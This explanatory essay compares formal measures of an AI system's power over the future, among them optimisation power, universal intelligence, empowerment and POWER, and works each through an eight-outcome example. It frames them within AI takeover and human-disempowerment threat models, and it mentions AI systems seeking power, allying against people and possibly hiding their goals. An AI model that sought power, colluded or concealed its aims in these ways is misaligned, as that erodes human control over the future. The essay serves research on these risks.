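# Measuring an AI system's power to change the future

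## What it means to have power over the future

Power over the future is the ability to make later states of the world turn out one way rather than another. Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that an AI system, or a large group of them, could come to have more influence over the future than humans do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count the permanent form of this as a separate catastrophe, alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. People might remain numerous and prosperous but have lost their influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic means of getting it back.

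Influence has no standard unit, so "more influence than" does not compare measured quantities. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a number between 0 (no meaningful influence) and 1 (strong influence), but warn that the scale is not calibrated and shows only that higher numbers mean more influence. They add that neither AI capability nor the human capacity to control it has an agreed measure, so subtracting one from the other is shorthand until somebody defines common units.

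A better measure would help people who argue about whether AI systems will have more influence than humans find out whether they disagree about the facts or only have different quantities in mind. It would also give forecasters a question they can eventually settle. "Will AI systems have more influence than humans by 2040?" has no answer until someone says what would count as a yes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a stated time span, and the same is presumably true of a probability of losing influence.

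Other papers aim to track change as it happens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in steps too subtle to notice until people have already ceded their authority. It proposes methods like time-series forecasting and longitudinal studies, but acknowledges that researchers still lack a formal framework for this gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has the narrower goal of giving researchers a working definition of disempowerment that they can apply to real conversations with AI assistants, but privacy restrictions limited its analysis to single chat transcripts.

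### Four distinctions inside "influence"

Changing the future is easier than steering it. In *Predictability*, the meteorologist Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He compared pairs of computer simulations of the atmosphere that began from slightly different conditions. Small errors in the coarse weather pattern tended to double in about three days, and errors in the finer structure in hours or less. He thought the evidence for this kind of instability was overwhelming, but he left the question about Texas open. He noted that if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and the same is true of every other flap by every other butterfly. He proposed that over the years such disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

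So the butterfly may change the future a great deal, but it doesn't steer it, because it can't choose the tornado over the calm day. Steering means changing the future in a direction the agent selects. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky ties this idea to preferences. If we think an agent is powerful and know something about what it prefers, we predict that the world will move towards outcomes it ranks higher.

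That prediction can come true even without power, since an agent may also get what it wants by luck. The political theorist Brian Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the actor desires. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his scheme. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. Someone who would get their way 70% of the time without trying, and 75% of the time with effort, has a lot of luck and little decisiveness. Barry defines power by how much opposition an actor can overcome, so it depends on how widely the actor would stay decisive if other people's preferences turned unfavourable. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that alone makes Mexico luckier,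 but not more powerful, than Costa Rica.

Lukes and Haglund don't think power and luck can be separated this cleanly. They dispute the political scientist Keith Dowding's claim that capitalists often owe their favourable treatment to "systematic luck", meaning that society's structure gives them what they want without their having to act. They argue that business owners constrain politicians just by carrying on with business, without trying to, because a government's electoral prospects depend on what those owners do. This looks like a difficulty for anyone who identifies power by looking for deliberate effort, and it would apply to an AI system on which an economy had come to depend.

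Having power is also different from using it. Dowding himself allowed that elites may keep their power in reserve for when they need it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds reserve power into a formal definition. He measures the power of a person who takes advice from an AI system by what that person can still guarantee whatever message the system could send, even if it never sends it. He takes this from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person lacks freedom while someone else could interfere with them at will, even if the interference never comes. *Who's in Charge?*, by contrast, defines its kind of disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. Researchers can count the traces that using power leaves, but they have to infer power in reserve from what would happen under conditions that may never arise.

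The distinction between "power to" and "power over" comes from political theory, and *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) applies it to AI. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, which Bales describes as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. "Power over" is a relation between agents, and Bales roughly defines it as the extent to which one person can get another to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. This definition is more useful if it also covers effects on what the other agent can do. For example, a landlord who changes the locks affects the tenant's options before the tenant does anything.

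Someone can have "power over" others without disempowering them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. Someone can also gain "power to" do things without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and so be able to do more, and the patients can do more too. Bales argues that writers on AI risk mostly mean "power to" when they say that AI systems will seek power, and that they need a separate argument to show that this would disempower humans.

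*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes two rival traditions in political theory. One reduces all social power to power over others, and the other treats the power to effect outcomes as the core notion. Formal work on AI has tended to start from the power to effect outcomes. For example, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and leaves aside people's capability to influence what others can attain.

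Finally, the power of one system differs from the power of a group. Bales notes that it is unclear how to count AI systems, since a thousand running copies of one model could be a thousand systems or one. His argument works either way, but comparing one agent's power with another's requires an answer. A single AI system that outperforms people in many domains might gain power, or several systems with different strengths might gain it by cooperating. He thinks their cooperation would depend on whether they can do the reasoning it requires, whether humans have anything to offer such an alliance, and whether AI systems have better ways to cooperate with one another than with people. Even without an alliance, many systems with narrow goals could each use a little power over people and, Bales suggests, together leave people unable to run their own lives, although no system aimed at that.

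The human side of the comparison has the same problem, because "humans" might mean one person, a government or everybody. Bales defines disenfranchisement as the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. By that definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised in a world ruled by one human dictator, even though most people there would have very little power over the future.

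### Some tools

The measures in the literature share a few technical ideas. One is the *outcome space*, the set of possible futures that a measure distinguishes. A weather forecaster might use a set with two outcomes, tornado and no tornado, or one with an outcome for every arrangement of clouds. If the set is finite, the simplest way to measure how much of the space a group of outcomes takes up is to count them, but if it is continuous, someone has to choose a rule for assigning sizes.

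A *baseline* is the course of events against which to measure an agent's influence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* represents it as a default probability distribution over outcomes, which can be read as what one expects if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action. Oberman's baseline is what the person would have done without the AI adviser. Baselines are hard to observe. Lorenz remarked that the atmosphere is not a controlled experiment, and that whoever disturbs it will never know what it would have done undisturbed. He could use simulations instead, but the models available for estimating how history would have gone without AI are much cruder.

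The *horizon* is how far ahead a measure extends. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, Hanson imagines someone a thousand years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within a few millennia. He argues that this person would still have found it very hard to change civilisation's course, because most of the ways a person can influence events act over years or decades. In his account, the effects of even deliberate efforts mostly fade with time, unlike the tiny disturbances that grow in Lorenz's atmosphere. An agent's influence over next year may therefore be a poor guide to its influence over the next century.

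Modellers often set the horizon with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ. They multiply the value of whatever happens *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, so that later events count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough effective horizon of about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99.

These pieces come together in a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions one after another. The model consists of:

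- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action;
- rewards, which give the value of what happens along the way.

For a driver, the state could be the present junction and the action a turn. The transition probabilities would account for closed roads, and the reward would be the value of reaching the destination. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the driver reached the junction makes no difference. A modeller who thinks part of the past matters has to include it in the state. Oberman does this with reliance on advice by including in the state the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the AI system, which the system's own messages can raise.

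The last tool is the *bit*, which counts how many times the possibilities are halved. Narrowing eight equally likely possibilities to four takes one bit, to two takes two bits, and to one takes three. In general, narrowing *N* equally likely possibilities to *n* takes log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. The result need not be a whole number. For example, narrowing eight possibilities to three takes about 1.4 bits. Bits were first useful as a common scale for information across very different settings, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores whether optimisation might have a common scale too.

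### The eight-outcome example

A small example helps to compare the formal measures. Left alone, the world ends in one of eight equally likely outcomes, numbered 1 to 8. Whoever holds the only set of controls must pick one outcome from a fixed list, and that outcome is certain to happen.

| Who holds the controls | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Each of outcomes 1 to 8 has probability 1/8 |
| The AI | The AI picks any one of outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
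| The humans | The humans pick outcome 7 or outcome 8 |

The numbers are labels, not rankings, and the set-up doesn't specify which outcomes the AI or the humans would prefer. It is a very small Markov decision process, with one starting state, eight final states, a single step between them and rewards not yet specified. It treats the humans as one agent and the AI as another. The lists describe "power held", since they state what each agent could choose before either has chosen. They also describe "power to", although whichever agent gets the controls shuts the other out.

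Who has more power over this future, the AI or the humans, and by how much?

The AI's list is twice as long as the humans', but this doesn't show that the AI has more power, let alone twice as much, because the lists have no outcome in common. The humans can secure outcomes 7 and 8, which the AI cannot, and neither can secure 5 or 6. If the humans could choose only outcome 1 or outcome 2, we would know that the AI had more power, though not how much more, because it could do everything they could and more. Oberman gives the everyday example of a person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. Each has an advantage that the other lacks, so ranking them requires something beyond the lists of what each can do.

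Anyone who wants a number for the AI and a number for the humans has to settle:

- which outcomes to tell apart;
- whose goals to use, if anyone's;
- which baseline to compare against;
- how far ahead to look;
- who counts as one agent.

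## Optimisation power, or how unlikely an outcome an agent achieves

One option is to judge outcomes by the agent's own goals. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring a mind, or any process that behaves like one, by how unlikely a random outcome would be to satisfy its preferences at least as well as the outcome it achieved. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a working vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla, so its designers achieved a very unlikely outcome.

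The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the result, which gives a score in bits.

A result that a random draw would match or beat once in a million tries scores about 20 bits. Because the score is a logarithm, scores on unrelated problems can be added. An agent that gets the best of eight outcomes on each of two unrelated problems scores 3 + 3 = 6 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 64 chance.

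The table applies this to the eight-outcome example, in which the AI can pick any of outcomes 1 to 4 and the humans can pick 7 or 8.

| Who holds the controls | Their favourites, in order | Best they can get | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The humans | 7 | 7 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The humans | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| The AI | 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 | 1 | 5/8 | 0.68 bits |
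| The humans | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |

An agent that gets its favourite outcome scores 3 bits, whether it is the AI or the humans. The AI's longer list helps only when its favourite outcome isn't on it, because the AI then has more second-best options to fall back on. In the second and third rows, the humans have the same controls and pick the same outcome, and only their preferences differ. They could raise their score from 1 bit to 3 by coming to like outcome 7 best. So by this measure, an AI system that persuaded people to want whatever they were going to get anyway would raise their power.

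The score also includes luck. When nobody is at the controls, a bystander who ranks the eight outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average without doing anything. That is slightly more than the humans score when they hold the controls and have to settle for their fourth choice. But luck is a poor explanation for high scores. The bystander's average never exceeds about 1.44 bits, however many equally likely outcomes there are, and a score of 20 bits happens by chance only about once in a million tries. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore treats a high score as strong evidence that something was optimising.

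### Which outcomes, and compared with what

The count depends on how finely someone divides up the future. Suppose we split each of outcomes 1 to 6 into ten variants that nobody cares to tell apart, and leave 7 and 8 whole, giving 62 outcomes. Humans who get their favourite, 7, now score 5.95 bits, while an AI that gets its favourite, any of the ten variants of outcome 1, scores 2.63. Their scores were equal before the split, which changed only how we describe the outcomes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a related complaint, that many real problems have no natural limit on the number of candidate solutions, and that adding more bad candidates often doesn't make a problem harder.

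*Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with the splitting by replacing the count with the probability that the agent would do at least this well by default. The ten variants of outcome 1 then share its original probability of 1/8, so both agents again score 3 bits. But this only works if we know what the default is.

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair could not work out how to specify the world "in the absence of" an optimiser. For an AI, the phrase could mean that the matter that makes it up has vanished, that the matter is there but inactive, or that the AI never existed. He found it easier to imagine an answer for an AI in a black box than for evolution or a forest fire.

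One commenter suggested replacing the AI's output with random noise, for example by treating every signal it could send down its network cable as equally likely. This separates skill from physical power. A paralysed person wouldn't score lower for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from their brain would raise it. That may be right for a measure of intelligence, but it is a drawback in a measure of influence, because the paralysed person can do less. Altair worried that this default would give a driver bits merely for not crashing, since random signals make a car swerve into things, whereas a car that gets no signals stays still. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

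### Inferring what the agent wants

For step 1 we need to know the agent's preferences, and we usually have to infer them from what it does. This can easily become circular: if we see the humans pick outcome 7 and conclude that 7 was their favourite, they score 3 bits, but by the same reasoning any agent would score 3 bits for any choice. In the comments on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that without some limit on which preferences are plausible, we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

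Yudkowsky's answer is to use some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and some to infer how powerful it is, then check whether these inferences predict the rest. They must improve prediction enough to justify assuming a mind with unknown preferences. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well as "it wants to land heads". Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, passes because we can predict that it will win much more easily than we can predict its moves.

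This seems a good answer for agents that we can watch many times under varying conditions. It helps less with an AI system's effect on the whole future, because we would see that only once and the system might have reasons to hide what it wants. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* observed that reliably working out an agent's own goal is one of the major unsolved problems in AI safety, so the definition may have to wait for a solution. Another commenter suggested trying every possible goal and keeping the one on which the agent scores highest, but noted that every agent's goal would then turn out to be obeying the laws of physics, since all agents do that perfectly.

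### Small targets and hard problems

In the comments on *Optimization*, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if everything slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope to follow.

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Toby gave an example in which the easier of two tasks scores higher. Each task requires a program to output 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but it takes much more intelligence.

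Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because our minds find the short program without noticeable effort. It would be harder for a searcher that tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. He thinks the human sense of what is impressive is complicated, and that we should build it out of optimisation power rather than the reverse. Legg had met these points in his own work on defining machine intelligence, and he still held that tiny targets are sometimes trivial to hit.

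Tim Tyler, another commenter, objected that the measure ignores time and computing power, so the "best" method is usually to try every possibility in turn. The same dispute came up under *How to measure optimisation power*, where the reply was that the outcome already reflects these limits. An AI that will be smashed in a year achieves nothing if it spends that year on an exhaustive search. On this view, the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm alone. Yudkowsky accepts that efficiency matters but assigns it to a different concept, intelligence, which he defines as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Even that division is awkward because, as a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* pointed out, something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for another goal, so what counts as a resource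 depends on what the agent ultimately wants.

Most of these objections treat optimisation power as a measure of intelligence, and they are much weaker if it is used to measure influence over the future. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He would then have far more optimisation power than Einstein without being more intelligent. That seems the right result for a measure of influence, because the effect on everyone else is the same whether an agent gets its way through intelligence or money.

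In other, more troublesome cases, the score also fails to track influence. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first earns vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. Perhaps a measure of influence should reward whoever has access to such a button. But the same commenter also described someone who is maximally happy watching television at home. That person gets a top score every evening, so an agent in an easy world can score as high as a strong agent.

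The measure can also understate an AI's power. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, to power endless checks that the coin is gone. It scores at most about 1 bit, because half of all coin flips would have satisfied the goal anyway. The measure leaves out the AI's control of the star because the AI's goal doesn't involve the star, even though that control would matter to anyone living nearby.

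### Attempts to repair the definition

Armstrong himself objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that the small improvement comes from the problem itself. If half of all solutions are already 99% as good as the best, another 100 bits of optimisation can't add much.

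Still, using only the order of preferences gives strange results when outcomes are uncertain. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by its expected number of bits. In the eight-outcome example, a gamble with even odds of the best and the worst outcome averages 1.5 bits, while a guarantee of the fourth-best scores 1. The gamble scores higher even if the agent finds its top four outcomes almost equally good and the worst one unbearable.

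One fix is to use *utilities*, numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another. But utilities, like temperatures, have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to all of them, or doubling them all, doesn't change which gambles the agent prefers, so it shouldn't change the measured optimisation power either.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome. The score then depends on what share of the default expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the eight equally likely outcomes have utilities 0 to 7, the best one supplies 7 of the total of 28, or a quarter, which is 2 bits. This passes the test for zero and unit, but the score now depends on what the worst outcome is. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening would change the score, even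 though an impossible event shouldn't matter. The post describes this as a way to make the score arbitrarily low, but in this example the score rises to almost exactly the 3 bits of Yudkowsky's original measure.

Altair based his measure on how an agent's expected utility changes over time. He wanted power to be positive whenever expected utility was rising, and he wanted constant power to produce exponential growth, because he thought optimisers naturally get better at improving things. He therefore defined power as the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility. This requires a utility scale with a non-arbitrary zero, and the formula breaks down when expected utility passes through that zero. Altair suggested that zero might mean having no resources and so being unable to do anything, but he was clearly uneasy about the formula.

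John Wentworth turns utilities into probabilities by doubling an outcome's probability for each extra unit of utility, then scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The ideal code for this distribution gives more likely outcomes shorter descriptions, and each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising expected description length. However, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that this equivalence doesn't supply a fixed unit, because doubling all the utilities doubles the bits of optimisation that separate one action from another.

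Arguments about AI have relied on the term without an agreed definition. *What is optimization power, formally?* argues that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* never properly defines it, and comes closest by relating it to a rate of change and to "recalcitrance", another vague term. Armstrong wrote in the comments that optimisation power is a good informal concept, and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

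### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid scoring an agent on a single outcome. They wanted one absolute scale for people, animals and machines of any kind, which an IQ score can't provide because it only ranks a person against a group. They took the idea of rewards from animal testing, where an experimenter can't tell a rat its goal but can reward it with food for the right behaviour.

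In their framework an agent, π, repeatedly acts in an environment, μ, which returns observations and rewards. Universal intelligence, written Υ, is a weighted sum of how well the agent does across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent expects in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 2-bit program has a weight of 1/4, and one with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one would get about 0.203 from the pair. An agent that earned 0.4 in the simpler one and 1 in the more complex one would get about 0.131.

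Wolpert and Macready (1997) help explain why the weights have to be unequal. They proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another, so a plain average over every possible problem can't separate good algorithms from bad ones. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, in the spirit of Occam's razor. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, which brings back some arbitrariness because that length depends on the programming language. The exact score is also impossible to compute, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment.

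Universal intelligence meets Legg's objection about easy targets better than optimisation power does, because an agent can't get a high score from one lucky or easy problem. But it measures general skill rather than influence on this world. Our world, with its present distribution of money, weapons and legal authority, is at most one very complicated environment in the sum, so it has almost no weight. The formula also puts every agent in the same position within each environment. In the eight-outcome example, it would test the AI and the humans with the same list of options, although they differ only in their lists. And because the rewards come from the environment, the formula doesn't include what the agent itself wants.

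One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an intelligent AI on a disk that has sensors and electricity but no way to affect anything outside itself. Its universal intelligence could be close to the maximum, because the formula scores how well it would do if someone connected it to each environment in turn. But it has no influence on the world unless someone connects it or acts on what it works out. To measure its power over this world, we would have to keep the world fixed and vary something else, such as its possible goals, as POWER does.

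## Empowerment and POWER, or how many futures an agent could choose

Optimisation power scores the outcome an agent gets, so we need to know how the agent ranks outcomes. Empowerment and POWER instead measure what outcomes are open to an agent before it chooses. Neither requires us to know what the agent wants, because empowerment ignores goals and POWER averages over many goals the agent might have. This makes them useful for AI systems whose goals nobody can yet identify reliably.

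### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that would be useful to any animal or machine. They noticed that money gives a person more options, and that other goods do the same for animals. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, and status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates. Strategy in the board game Othello improved when players discovered that those with more "mobility", meaning more available moves, do better on average. In a 2013 introduction to the field, also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to own one. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open.

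Two of an agent's possible actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions, so counting actions doesn't measure how many futures the agent could choose. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's action is the message sent, and what its sensors register later is the message received. The choice of action made all the difference it could if we can work out from the later reading exactly which action the agent took, and no difference that the agent could detect if the reading gives no clue.

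*Mutual information* puts a number on this. For an action A and a later sensor reading S, it is:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the reading, or how uncertain we are about it, in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference is how much of the uncertainty the action accounts for.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing would score 0, however much it could have done. Empowerment is therefore the highest value of I(A; S) over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices, which engineers call the *channel capacity*:

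Empowerment = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions

Because we take the maximum, this measures the power an agent has rather than the power it uses. To look further ahead, we can treat a sequence of *n* actions as a single action and read the sensor at the end.

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, an agent's empowerment is log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of states it can reach. Salge and colleagues give the proof. Once we know the action we know the result, so H(S | A) is 0 and only H(S) is left. H(S) is highest when all *N* states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by randomising its actions, and it then equals log₂ *N*.

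In the eight-outcome example, the AI can reach four final states, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The humans can reach two, so they have log₂ 2 = 1 bit. By this measure the AI has twice as much power as the humans. Giving the humans a second button for outcome 7 wouldn't increase their empowerment, because they can already reach that outcome.

### What empowerment counts

The humans have 1 bit only if they can tell outcome 7 from outcome 8. If they couldn't, they would have 0 bits, even though they decide which of the two happens. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined empowerment this way. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, you will never know you have that control. They don't count control of this kind.

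Measuring an agent's effect on its own sensors makes sense for a quantity that an organism is supposed to work out for itself, but less sense for influence over the future. A factory owner whose smoke acidifies a distant lake has changed the lake, even if they never hear about it. Much of the later work avoids this problem by measuring the effect on the state of the world instead.

But someone has to decide which differences between states count. Suppose we again split each of outcomes 1 to 6 into ten variants. If chance determines the variant, the AI still has 2 bits, because the variant doesn't depend on what the AI did. This is better than optimisation power, which changed when only the description did. But if the AI can choose the variant, it can reach 40 states and has 5.32 bits, even though nobody cares which variant occurs.

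*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment would leave them unable to attain any of their goals. The person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides what the person's actions will control. If the robot connects them to a board of seven switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. None of the switches affects the goals. If the robot connects the person's actions to the goals instead, the person can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or never. The person is then certain to get what they want, but there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits, so a robot that tried to maximise their empowerment would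 choose the switches.

### Noise and the cost of calculation

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the action harder to infer from the result. Suppose the humans' controls produce the wrong result one time in ten, giving 8 when they choose 7 and 7 when they choose 8. Their empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the controls are wrong half the time, the choice has no effect on the result and their empowerment is 0 bits.

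If the controls slip every time, the humans are back to 1 bit. Someone who knows that the controls always deliver the opposite outcome can choose 7 to get 8, so the controls are as good as normal ones for them, but someone who doesn't know gets the wrong outcome every time. The capacity is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether people can use the influence it measures.

The calculation also grows quickly. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. It has 5ⁿ possible sequences of *n* moves, which is 3,125 for five moves and nearly 10 million for ten. If the maze is deterministic, we only need to count the squares the agent can reach. If it is noisy, we have to find the best distribution over all those sequences, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with a distribution, such as a uniform one,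 and measures how much each sequence's results differ from the average result. It then shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most, and repeats these steps until the answer barely changes.

Each round uses the probability of every possible result of every sequence. When the states are continuous, like a robot's position and speed, programmers have to estimate these probabilities by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot to do while operating, and proposes a faster method. Faster methods wouldn't help much in predicting whether AI systems will have more influence than humans, because nobody knows how likely different states of the world in 2040 are, given what a company or a government might do now.

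Most calculations also assume that the agent commits to all its actions in advance. Salge and colleagues mention an example in which an agent has more empowerment if it can react to events, though they expected the difference to be small in most settings. The difference is presumably large over decades. A government that had to decide today on every policy for the next twenty years would have much less influence than one that could respond to events.

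Empowerment also depends on the horizon, *n*, which someone has to choose. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) constructed an environment in which empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even, so it never converges as *n* grows. They also compared two environments that have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though the agent in one has more control over what happens before the final state. They acknowledged that measuring the whole history rather than its last state might fix such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues now define empowerment this way, and also let the person react to events.

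### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work in Markov decision processes, where a goal is a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Their definition, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- *s* is the agent's present state.
- γ is the discount factor.
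- R is a possible goal, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in the present state.
- V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect from *s* onwards if R were its goal and it acted perfectly.
- E is the average over a distribution of possible goals, 𝒟.

The average of V* alone has two faults as a measure of control. It credits the agent with the reward for its present state, which the agent can no longer change, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, if an agent is stuck forever in one state whose reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, its average V* is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although it has no choices. POWER subtracts R(s) to remove the first fault and multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to remove the second. The weights on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this factor turns the sum into an average reward per step.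 The stuck agent then has a POWER of 1/2 at every value of γ.

To apply this to the eight-outcome example, suppose the world stays in whichever final outcome it reaches, and each outcome's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Whoever holds the controls picks the outcome on their list with the highest reward, so their POWER is the expected maximum of the rewards on the list. For *n* outcomes this is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the AI's POWER is 4/5 and the humans' is 2/3.

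| Number of outcomes on the list | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 (the humans) | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 4 (the AI) | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 8/9 |

So the AI has twice as much empowerment as the humans but only 1.2 times as much POWER. Each doubling of the list adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER by less each time, because an agent that already has a few good options gains little from more.

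The figure of 1.2 depends on where we put zero. An agent with no choice still has a POWER of 1/2, since it gets an average reward by luck. If we subtract that, the AI has 0.30 and the humans have 0.17, and the ratio is 1.8. If we instead add 1 to every reward, which doesn't change anyone's best choice, the ratio falls to 1.08. Some repairs to optimisation power have the same problem with utilities, and POWER's normalisation doesn't remove it. The AI still has more POWER than the humans after either change, but "1.2 times as powerful" doesn't mean much by itself.

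Noise also affects the two measures differently. The humans lose almost half their empowerment when their controls slip one time in ten, but their POWER drops only from 0.67 to 0.63, because they still get the outcome they prefer nine times out of ten.

### Which goals to average over

Calculating POWER requires a distribution over possible goals, but not the agent's actual goal. Turner and colleagues write that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution". In their example, an agent that has entered a state it can never leave still has the maximum possible POWER if the only goal in the distribution is to be in that state.

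Less extreme distributions can also reverse the order of the AI and the humans.

| Rewards of the eight outcomes | The AI's POWER | The humans' POWER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is independent, between 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| One outcome, equally likely to be any, is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| One outcome, equally likely to be any, is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
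| As in the first row, but outcomes 1 to 4 always have the same reward as one another | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| As in the first row, but outcomes 1 to 4 are worth at most 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

In the last row, outcomes 1 to 4 might be worlds without enough fresh water, which would be bad for most human goals. The AI's choice among them is then worth less than the humans' choice between two better worlds. Having the rewards of outcomes 1 to 4 run from 0 to 5/6 instead of 0 to 1 is enough to make the two choices worth the same.

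The row above it seems to me a more worrying test of the measure, because no outcome is worse than any other on average. Outcomes 1 to 4 might be the same world except for the colour of the flag. The AI's four options would then effectively be one, so the humans have more POWER, but empowerment would still give the AI 2 bits.

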